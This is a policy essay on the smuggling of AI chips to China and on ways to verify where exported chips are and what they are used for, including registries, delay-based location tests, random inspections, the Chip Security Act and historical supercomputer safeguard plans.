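| November 23, 2026 | The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to its trade blacklist |

The government blacklisted Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. Waiting can be reasonable, since a public listing warns suspects and the government needs evidence to justify it. But Megaspeed could keep importing in the meantime. Some of the $787 million may have been for orders placed before the cutoff, and importing chips into Southeast Asia was not necessarily illegal. Even so, a temporary hold in 2025 would have given investigators time to find out where the earlier chips were.

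Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, has an office in Johor and imports servers for data centers that it rents. The Malaysian trade ministry made routine verification visits to those data centers but denies that it cleared Megaspeed, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). The ministry is right to distinguish the two, because an official can see that a rented hall contains servers without learning whether others have left the country.

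Singapore's investigators found insufficient evidence that a former Megaspeed director had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases, partly because they had received little information about Super Micro despite asking for it in 2025, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026). To prove that a buyer lied to a seller, police need to know what the buyer told the seller, and those records may be in the seller's country. The US often asks hubs for help with its own cases and should expect to answer such requests quickly. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

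Malaysian police have also been investigating chip diversion since April 2025, after American allegations. They are looking at whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

### How the cases came to light

Journalists have also uncovered diversion. Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia chips at a Chinese data center and traced one server rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). The rack contained GB300 chips, which are far more powerful than the H200. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes purchases by universities that the US had blacklisted.

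| Case | First known lead | End-use check |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Not disclosed | None mentioned |
| Super Micro servers | Not given by Alvarez & Marsal | None mentioned by Alvarez & Marsal |
| Thai front company | Not given by Alvarez & Marsal | None mentioned by Alvarez & Marsal |
| Aperia Group | Anonymous tip | None mentioned |
| Megaspeed | Commerce Department monitoring | Visits by Malaysian officials; no American visit mentioned |
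| GB300 rack in China | Tracing by Bloomberg | None mentioned |
| Chinese universities | Records | None mentioned |

The first lead is known for four of the seven cases. None of the four is known to have started with an end-use check, though the Commerce Department's "monitoring" of Megaspeed could have included one. This is only weak evidence that the checks don't find smugglers, because even if one case in five began with a check, there would be a 41 percent chance that none of these four did. As with diverted weapons, a list of known leads probably also overstates the share that came from journalists.

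Still, the known leads came from people and records that an officer would be unlikely to encounter on a scheduled visit. Smuggling on this scale needs warehouse workers, drivers, technicians and accountants, and any of them could report it. BIS could pay for such reports. A reward of 1 percent of the value of the chips in Operation Gatekeeper would have been $1.6 million, a large sum for a warehouse worker. Rewards would attract false accusations, including from competitors, so BIS would need staff to check the reports.

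Field tracing generally works poorly for equipment in locked buildings. Bloomberg managed to trace one GB300 rack, but that doesn't show how many others had taken the same route. Purchase records can cover more chips, though a record that mentions only "Nvidia chips" may refer to models that anyone could buy legally.

Officials also have to act on the smuggling that investigators find. Unnamed insiders told CBS News that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Their account is hard to judge without names or case files. The Commerce Secretary is due to testify to the Senate committee on December 17, 2026. If the insiders are right, the number of prosecutions understates how much smuggling investigators found.

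### How many chips smugglers move

In its 2023 paper, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. It had little evidence beyond reports from Shenzhen's electronics markets and items such as a video on Chinese social media of someone with four H100s.

The paper also estimated how many chips smugglers could obtain if they made a concerted effort. It examined the possible routes and how well BIS and the large exporters screened buyers, then simulated the two routes that seemed most suitable for large quantities, assuming that BIS would keep roughly the same funding. It estimated thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, but the simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. The highest result equals about 4 percent of all AI chips made worldwide in 2025.

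A later CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is well above what CNAS had considered likely for a concerted effort two years earlier, but the estimate is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

The prosecuted cases give a rough comparison if we apply the $40,000 price to the two American cases with a known value and assume eight chips per Singapore server.

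| Case | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | 4,000 |
| Aperia Group (917 servers) | 7,300 |
| Super Micro servers | 62,500 |
| Total | 73,800 |

The total is 53 percent of the 2025 report's median, but this percentage should not be treated as a detection rate. It depends mostly on the Super Micro case, an unproven indictment, and drops to 8 percent without it. It also depends on which estimate of smuggling is used. It would be 25 percent with an estimate of 300,000 smuggled chips and over 700 percent with an estimate of 10,000, though a detection rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

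The impossible result arises partly because the estimate and the cases cover different periods. The estimate covers only 2024, while the conduct in the Singapore case began in 2023 and Operation Gatekeeper continued into 2025. The cases may also overlap, since Super Micro was one of the suppliers in the Singapore case. And the value of the Super Micro servers includes processors, memory and other parts, so they may have held fewer chips than the table suggests.

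Even with perfect dates and prices, the number of prosecuted chips for 2024 would probably keep growing, because BIS cases usually take four to five years to close and some smuggling from that year may not lead to charges until 2028 or later. The estimates would also still depend partly on what investigators and journalists have already found. When a large case becomes public, researchers have reason to raise their estimate of what remains hidden, so the calculated detection rate could fall just after a major enforcement success.

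Until BIS carries out random inspections, the known cases are most useful as a minimum estimate of smuggling. The guilty pleas in Operation Gatekeeper show that a single network could handle thousands of chips within eight months, even if some never arrived. CNAS wrote in 2023 that an AI lab needed thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a frontier model, and that enforcement should ideally limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Frontier developers now use far more chips, but smuggling has clearly exceeded the target CNAS set.

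### Nvidia's changing account

For years, Nvidia and Huang said that nobody was diverting the company's most advanced chips to China. At the December hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR reports that this was his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling. Investigators learned little from it, because the Justice Department had announced the Houston company's guilty plea a year earlier.

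Huang still says that Nvidia complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). His explanation is that "the supply chain is very complicated" (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which build them into servers and sell those to others. Some senators accused him of willful blindness, and several questioned him about a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, for which he apologized.

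Both claims can be true. Nvidia could have followed every rule and still lost track of its chips after a server maker resold them. The rack that Bloomberg traced to Gigabyte fits this account. But if Nvidia's products reach buyers mainly through other companies, a no-sell list that binds only Nvidia will not stop a determined buyer. Server makers and their distributors would have to apply the same list, and Megaspeed's imports may have continued because it did not bind them.

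Nvidia also had a warning before it cut Megaspeed off. Huang testified that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia later became aware, on a date he did not give, that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centers. The State Department's Blue Lantern program counts a refusal to cooperate against the buyer. A chip maker could do the same and stop supplying a customer as soon as the customer refused to show its chips, without having to prove that any were missing.

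Nvidia would lose sales under such a policy, and a competitor might take the customer. A voluntary rule would therefore probably work less well than one BIS imposed on every large chip and server maker.

### Smuggling compared with legal access

Some argue that smuggling is a minor problem because Chinese companies can get so much computing power legally. The argument was strong in 2023. CNAS noted that Chinese technology companies had recently ordered $5 billion of American AI chips that fell below the limits then in force. If smugglers brought in 2,000 controlled chips that year at $40,000 each, the legal orders were worth about 60 times as much. However, the United States tightened its limits that autumn, which may have stopped some deliveries.

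The comparison is less clear for 2026. The US approved nearly 900,000 chips for sale to China in six months, more than six times the median estimate for smuggling in all of 2024, but far fewer were delivered.

The argument that legal access to chips is much larger than smuggling is probably better based on chips outside mainland China. If ByteDance and Tencent each used their full reported allowance of up to 100,000 H200s, most of them abroad, together they would have more chips than the median estimate for smuggling in 2024. They could also rent chips in other companies' data centers. No one has published a reliable total for rented chips, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

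Even if that is correct, a smuggled chip can matter more than a rented one. The US can order a data center in Malaysia to cut off a customer, but it has no such power over a server in Shenzhen. A Chinese military laboratory would also be reluctant to run secret work on machines in another country. And smugglers can supply chips that BIS has a presumption against licensing for China, like the GB300s that Bloomberg found. Legal access is probably the larger gap in efforts to slow commercial AI development in China, but even a few thousand smuggled chips could be a serious problem if the aim is to keep the best ones from the Chinese military.

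The two routes also affect each other. A Chinese company that can rent H200s cheaply in Johor has little reason to pay a smuggler for them. If the November 2026 rule makes renting harder, some of that demand will move to smuggled chips, so BIS should expect more diversion attempts just as its officers take on the new licensing work.

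## Verifying where AI chips are after delivery

BIS usually starts with a suspicious sale and then sends someone to look for the goods. For AI chips, it could instead keep a record of where every chip should be and send someone when a chip isn't there. That would take a registry, a duty to report changes, a remote location test, random inspections, and visits to follow up on discrepancies.

### A registry of chips and owners

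In 2023, CNAS argued that the main problem in enforcing AI chip controls was that BIS had no reliable way to know where the chips should be. It proposed a registry of exported AI chips. BIS would require a license for each export but normally approve it, and the exporter would report the details. For each chip, the registry would need at least the serial number, the owner, the site and the date someone last confirmed the chip was there.

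A registry would give officers the list of serial numbers they need before a visit. It would also cover buyers who need no license, if BIS made their suppliers report too. In GAO's study of transshipment hubs, nearly all the problems found after delivery involved unlicensed goods.

A registry of exports would miss chips that leave the US secretly. In Operation Gatekeeper, the smugglers allegedly told some sellers that the chips were for American customers. A registry that started at the factory would at least contain those chips' serial numbers, so if one turned up in Shenzhen, investigators would know whom to question first.

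Someone also has to keep the registry up to date. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Nvidia's chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. If each seller instead answered only for its own customer, nobody would be responsible for the chips after the third sale.

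### Reporting resales, moves and failures

A registry becomes outdated as soon as an owner sells or moves a chip. CNAS (2025) therefore proposed that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* reports that the researchers especially recommended this for transactions abroad that involve more than 100 controlled computers or similar items. Companies would have to notify BIS within a month of beginning the transaction.

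Both numbers seem too generous. If each server counts as one item, the Johor company could resell all 100 of its servers, with 800 chips inside, without reporting anything. Goods can also pass through a transshipment hub in much less than a month. The radio modules that ended up in Iraqi bombs left Singapore within about a week of leaving the US. BIS could instead require notice before any move, as Congress did for computer exports in 1998. This would create more paperwork for small transactions, but a database can handle that more easily than an officer can.

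The duty to report would help most with traders, who can currently explain an empty storeroom by saying they resold the goods. If they had to report every resale, an empty storeroom with no report would itself be a violation, and BIS wouldn't have to prove where the goods went.

Owners would also have to report chips that break. CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of AI chips in heavy use fail each year, or 500 a year in a registry of 10,000. If owners did not report these failures, the registry would keep listing the failed chips, just as the American weapons database kept listing missiles that Ukraine had already fired. A smuggler could also report working chips as broken. BIS could require owners to return failed chips to the manufacturer or keep them for inspection. It could also look more closely at any site that reported far more failures than similar ones.

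The registry shows where owners claim their chips are, but a determined smuggler can still lie, so BIS needs some way to test the claims.

### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

The most promising remote test relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. Researchers call it delay-based or ping-based location verification. It has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
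2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the signal covers at most 200*t* km, so the chip can be at most 100*t* km away.

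If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

The owner can't get around this by relaying the message. If a computer in Johor forwards the random number to a chip in Shenzhen, it has to wait for the signature to come back, which adds to the time measured in Singapore. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it seem closer.

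A slow reply is therefore ambiguous, because one that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Hong Kong, or from Johor over a congested network. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, since congestion varies while the distance stays the same.

The 100*t* rule also assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fiber, but radio and laser links are faster. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes a stricter rule that uses the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the maximum distance by half.

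| Fastest reply to Singapore | Maximum distance through fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, closer than Hong Kong. An 8-millisecond reply rules out Hainan as the chip's location whether or not the signal went through fiber, but a 15-millisecond reply rules it out only if the signal went through fiber.

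The test is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper estimated that the system would cost under $1 million to set up. A former Intel engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* did not expect the work on the chips to be very difficult. The chips already have the necessary hardware, so Nvidia would only have to update the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

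End-use checks are rare, and their results quickly go out of date. A server could check the location of every registered chip each week, without an officer needing a foreign government's permission to enter a building.

### What the test misses

The test places a chip within a region, not a specific building. The 800 km circle around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia and parts of Indonesia and Thailand. Using several servers can narrow the region, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. But CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Johor Bahru is closer to Singapore than that. If the Johor company sold half its servers to a firm across town, the test would not detect it.

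Location is even harder to verify for chips near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to confirm that the chip had not crossed the border. That limit includes the time the chip needs to sign the number.

Chips that are switched off or in transit do not respond to the test. Avellar notes that the test reveals little during shipping and warehousing, which is when the smugglers in the Singapore module case moved their goods. For this stage, American authorities have hidden physical trackers in the packaging of selected server shipments and sometimes inside the servers, according to Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. But the authorities have to pick the right shipment first, and a smuggler who repacks the servers may find the tracker.

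A chip that goes offline can still help inspectors find smuggling. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that once a smuggled chip goes offline, it no longer provides proof that it has not been smuggled. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 registered chips are in China and offline, and that 2 percent of the other 9,900 are offline for innocent reasons such as repairs. BIS would then see 298 offline chips, about a third of them smuggled. An officer who checked a random offline chip would be over 30 times as likely to uncover smuggling as one who checked a random registered chip. The advantage would shrink if many honest data centers kept their chips offline for security.

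The most serious weakness is probably the secret key. Someone who extracts it from a chip can ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Johor to send fast, correctly signed replies in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. They re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

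So far there is little public evidence of how the whole system would perform. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the delay test on Nvidia's H100 chips. This suggests the method works on existing chips whose owners cooperate. A better trial would give chips to a team of skilled engineers and pay them if they make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

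### Checking chips at random

Random inspections can catch an owner who has defeated the remote test. They are also more practical for registered chips than for exports in general, because every chip in the registry is worth smuggling. If BIS had inspected exports at random, it would have had about a 1 percent chance of selecting a smuggler with 100 shipments.

Let *m* be the share of registered chips that are missing and *s* the chance that an inspector notices a missing chip. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one gap, BIS has to check about

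*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *ms*)

chips. For a 95 percent chance in a registry of 10,000 chips, the numbers are:

| Share missing | Checks needed if inspectors notice every gap | Checks needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The number of inspections needed depends heavily on their quality. An inspector who accepts a photograph of a label instead of reading the chip's own serial number may need twice as many checks, or far more, to get the same result.

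The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but chips come in servers of eight. BIS could reach 59 checks quickly by checking nearly all the chips in eight servers. But if the smuggler had removed whole servers, BIS would have only eight independent chances to find that any were missing. With 5 percent of servers missing, its probability of finding out would be 34 percent instead of 95 percent. BIS should therefore check one chip in each of 59 servers.

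This makes travel the main expense. If the 10,000 chips were spread evenly over 20 data centers, a random sample of 59 would probably require visits to 19 of them. In 2023, CNAS suggested a cheaper method, in which BIS would pick chips at random every two weeks and have the owners mail them at short notice to one of 30 American offices abroad. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and return it within a day or two. The deadline would leave owners too little time to bring back a chip that had been smuggled to China.

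CNAS calculated that if 10,000 of 1 million exported chips had gone missing, 229 inspections would give a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss. It estimated that each inspection would cost $200, excluding staff and equipment. With staff and equipment included, a program of 500 inspections would cost about $10.9 million a year, or almost $22,000 per inspection. For 5,000 inspections, the average falls to about $2,400 because most of the costs are fixed.

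A random sample could also show roughly how many chips are missing, which BIS's current checks can't. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the CSET researchers, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If BIS checked 1,000 registered chips at random and could not find 100 of them, it could estimate that about 8 to 12 percent of all registered chips were missing. Some of those would be broken chips that nobody had reported, and the result would not cover chips outside the registry, but it would still be much better evidence than anyone has now.

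### Who should inspect, and how

Avellar compares visits, video inspections and delay tests as ways to verify location, and CSET examined a wider set of methods.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High; needs many staff | Covers few sites |
| Video inspection | Lower | Owners can stage or fake the video |
| Mail-in inspection | About $2,400 to $22,000 each in CNAS's plan | CSET considers it insufficiently secure |
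| Delay test | Relatively low | Gives only a region; misses chips in transit or offline |

Video has become less reliable because AI can create convincing fake footage. An auditor who directs the camera live and asks the technician to open a randomly chosen server is harder to fool than one who watches a recording, but still can't be sure which building the camera is in. Video works better with a delay test, which can confirm that the chips on screen are at least in the right region.

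CSET's researchers compared delay tests with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. According to Tavenner, inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay tests in any of them. The simulation can't show how often smugglers would defeat the delay test in practice, because nobody has published data on that. The researchers still want some physical inspections as a supplement.

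Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors to check chips for exporters, rather than make every inspection itself. No such system exists yet, but one would help with the shortage of officers. A local auditor might also get into buildings where the host government would not welcome an American official.

Auditors may have a conflict of interest, as did the commercial officers who once made end-use checks, because an auditor who wants to keep a client may overlook missing chips. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a fee on all exporters, and repeating some of their inspections. If an auditor had falsified 10 of 100 reports, BIS would have about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one by repeating 20 randomly chosen inspections, provided the chips did not move in the meantime.

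### When something looks wrong

Avellar proposes using delay tests first and having inspectors follow up, in person or by video, when a result is suspicious. BIS's officers would then spend less time on sales that looked odd in shipping records and more on particular chips that had stopped responding, responded from too far away or failed a random check.

A video call is the quickest response, but it also warns the owner. A call is probably enough if one server has not reported for a month. If 50 servers stop reporting in the same week, BIS should immediately send an officer, who should ask to see those 50 by serial number.

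The officer still needs access to inspect the chips, which BIS should make a condition of sale. The visit may also come too late to recover them. If the chips have been moved from Johor to Shenzhen, for example, the officer can only confirm that they are no longer in Johor. CNAS suggested that BIS could then investigate the current and previous owners, or issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from receiving American exports for a limited time.

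In its Russia-related checks, over a third of the buyers BIS could not verify were missing from its Watch List. More leads will not help much if BIS handles them the same way. A registry of a million chips would produce 20,000 alerts if 2 percent of the chips were not reporting. BIS would have to group the alerts by site and owner and decide in advance which ones require a visit. For example, it could visit a site when more than 5 percent of the chips there had not reported for over 30 days.

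### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require part of this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical blog post by a non-lawyer, quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year, the Commerce Department must require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether someone has diverted them.
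- Also within a year, it must issue a rule on reporting to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including after tampering.
- The department must study stronger mechanisms and may require them within two years of finishing the study.
- It may keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user.

The "mechanism" could be quite weak. The options include inspections, company statements and ping-based tests, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department accepted company statements, it would be relying on promises again. CSET favors letting companies choose their method at first, but only among methods that meet its standards for security and accuracy. It thinks only pings and physical inspections currently qualify.

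Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so owners could hide evidence before the inspectors arrive. Random timing is clearly better. But with a good registry, advance notice would help a smuggler less than it does now, because the smuggler would have to bring back the specific chips listed in it.

Rehman also wants the location records to be mandatory, and I think this is the more important criticism. If BIS doesn't know where a chip should be, a location test can show that the chip is outside China but not that its owner moved it without reporting the move.

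The bill is not yet law. Congressional leaders plan to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott signaled his support on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and leaders expected to release the text within days. If the March deadlines survive and the president signs the bill in December, the first requirements could take until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until the end of 2030.

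In January 2025, BIS offered some foreign data centers easier access to chips if they could show that the chips had not left the country, and it named delay-based tests as one way to do so, as Burga describes. That offer was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS repealed in November 2026. The replacement rule mainly concerns who uses the chips, so BIS appears to have no general requirement for location tests.

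### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the company announced on November 30, 2026, that "neoclouds" outside the US, meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

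This step is significant because it applies to companies like Megaspeed. But 100,000 chips would have been only a tenth of CNAS's estimate of exported AI chips in 2023, and the total is surely much larger now. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The requirement also wouldn't affect a smuggler who posed as an American customer or as a foreign company that used its own chips.

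Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and it could lose a sale and be embarrassed in front of Congress each time it found a smuggled chip. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that measure the delays. Nvidia's software could still provide the chips' replies. The company is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). This may help, but it does not make the checks independent.

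### Objections from Nvidia and China

The chip industry first objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Nvidia has since made its own version mandatory for some customers, so it's hard to argue that a basic test is infeasible, though it's still fair to call the technology's resistance to smugglers untested.

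Nvidia objects on security grounds, saying its chips should contain "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the test would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the models or data on it. It adds that chip operators already collect more detailed information, such as power use and temperature, and that the bill rules out kill switches. The bill would allow on-site audits of data centers that stay offline for security.

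This answers the objection to the test itself, but foreign buyers also have to consider what might come later. IAPS wrote in 2024 that regulators could one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places if the chips had further mechanisms. Burga also suggests making chips less useful if someone moves them to such places. A buyer in Malaysia could reasonably worry that a location test is the first step toward such controls. Congress could reduce this worry by keeping the ban on kill switches in the final law, and Nvidia could let outside experts inspect the firmware.

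China has objected too. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That argument is stronger against the other two bills, which would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, than against a location test, which blocks no legal sale. The fear of backdoors is more understandable, since a Chinese company that legally buys American chips has no easy way to confirm what their firmware does.

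The commercial objection is that buyers will choose chips without such a test. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill was not viable and risked doing more harm than good. The number of customers Nvidia would lose depends on what else they can buy and what they get for accepting the test. Burga proposed letting a company in a less trusted country buy up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a license if the chips had security features, but only 200 if they did not.

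The license exception that Burga wanted to change was tied to the old rules, but BIS could offer a similar trade now in places such as Malaysia by deciding faster on license applications from buyers whose existing chips respond to location tests and match the registry. Honest data center operators would then have a commercial reason to want the test, and BIS officers could spend more time on buyers who refused it.

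## Verifying what AI chips are used for

A location test or a list of serial numbers can show that 100 servers are in Johor, but neither shows what the servers are computing. American officials had the same problem with the high-performance computers that Congress ordered them in 1997 to visit. In May 2000, GAO told a Senate committee that the visits, "as traditionally conducted", did not verify how buyers used the computers. Energy Department officials had told GAO that a computer's use was easy to conceal. Inspectors could examine the data on a computer, but GAO said this would be costly and intrusive and would take expert analysis.

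### What inspectors asked in 1998

The Commerce Department told its inspectors to check how items were used. In its 1999 review, GAO listed the questions in the department's guidelines, and most of those questions would still make sense in an AI data center.

| Question for the inspector | What a walk through an AI data center shows |
|---|---|
| What is the serial number, and has anyone upgraded the machine? | The number, if the officer can open the server |
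| Where is the computer, or who has it now? | The location of the machines that are there |
| Does the use match the stated purpose? | Only that the machines are running |
| Does anyone have remote access, and for what purpose? | Network cables |
| Is the site secure, or even too secure for a commercial business? | Guards and locks, which any AI data center would have |
| Are there signs of military ownership or weapons work? | Whatever the staff say or leave in view |

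The question about remote access is now the most important, because nearly all the users of an AI data center are somewhere else and the technicians on site may not know who is using it. The officer can ask the manager for a customer list, but needs records to check it against.

A computer can also switch tasks in seconds, so an owner who expects a visit can pause the forbidden work. China's 1998 arrangement made evasion even easier because it ruled out visits more than six months after a computer arrived.

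### Safeguard plans for supercomputers

For the most sensitive sales, the US did not rely on visits alone. It could require a safeguard plan, in which the buyer agreed to continuous supervision. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the agency now called BIS, lists 36 conditions that officials could choose from. At their strictest:

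- The exporter stationed its own staff at the site, and they were present when the buyer's security staff opened accounts or assigned passwords.
- The security staff inspected usage logs every day, and could stop a program and examine its output.
- Each program needed approval before it could use the computer's full resources.
- Users could not exceed a monthly limit on processor time without American permission.
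- An outside consultant audited the computer's use every quarter, at the buyer's expense.
- American officials could inspect programs, logs and users at short notice, at least once a year.

The computer could also be required to record a statistical profile of each job. This was an early version of the methods researchers now propose for AI chips.

The best-documented case is in India. In October 1987, the US agreed to sell India a $20 million Cray supercomputer for monsoon research, after India settled for a less powerful model than it had wanted (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The machine went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi and was under strict conditions and direct American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, *Fray over Cray*, 1996).

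In May 1992, the Indian press reported that scientists had been refused time on the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray cited this as proof that its safeguards worked, according to a 1993 news article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). The refusal is good evidence that the safeguards stopped people who asked openly, but it does not show whether anyone ran forbidden calculations while claiming to do weather research.

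For a second proposed sale, Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science. American officials argued for two years over how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small computers and which India could use for any purpose, including nuclear work. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy.

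That figure probably overstates what India gained. Its nuclear research center had also built its own computers, but in 1996 it was planning to buy a Cray because its own machines would have needed modification for some jobs. Still, a safeguard plan controls only the computer it covers. For AI chips, such plans will work best while the chips buyers can get elsewhere are much worse.

Safeguards also require a site that officials can enter. In 1995, an American interagency group voted against selling Israel a Cray supercomputer for a secret military site. The government then relaxed its rules so that the machine no longer needed a safeguard plan, which allowed the sale, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. The Wisconsin Project campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

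Shared computers were another problem. When Israel wanted a Cray supercomputer for a university network, one American official called the conditions "just a fig leaf" because skilled scientists could get around them, the Wisconsin Project reported in *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Cray thought weapons designers would not risk exposing their software on an open network. That argument would be weaker for a cloud data center, which has far more users and can keep each customer's work private from the others.

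BIS later adopted a lighter standard plan. According to BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a web page archived in 2008, buyers had to keep two years of usage logs and get permission before giving anyone remote computing access. The plan defined computing access as the ability to create, load or run a program. Customers who only entered transactions into an approved program, such as a bank's, did not count as having it. This distinction would be useful for AI, because a company that rents whole servers can train any model it likes, which someone typing questions into a chatbot cannot do.

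The export regulations still required safeguard plans for high-performance computers in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them. BIS could therefore adapt an existing tool for AI data centers. But usage logs are of little value unless officials read them, and GAO found in 2000 that the government made only limited efforts to monitor compliance with license conditions for computers and relied largely on exporters to do it.

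### What a chip count establishes

Even without logs, a reliable count of chips limits how much training the owner could have done:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H200 on 16-bit numbers. If they achieve 40 percent of that for 30 days, they perform

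10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^25 operations

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. With the same number of chips, the data center could therefore have spent the month training one model with 10^25 operations, training 33 models the size of GPT-3, or only serving users.

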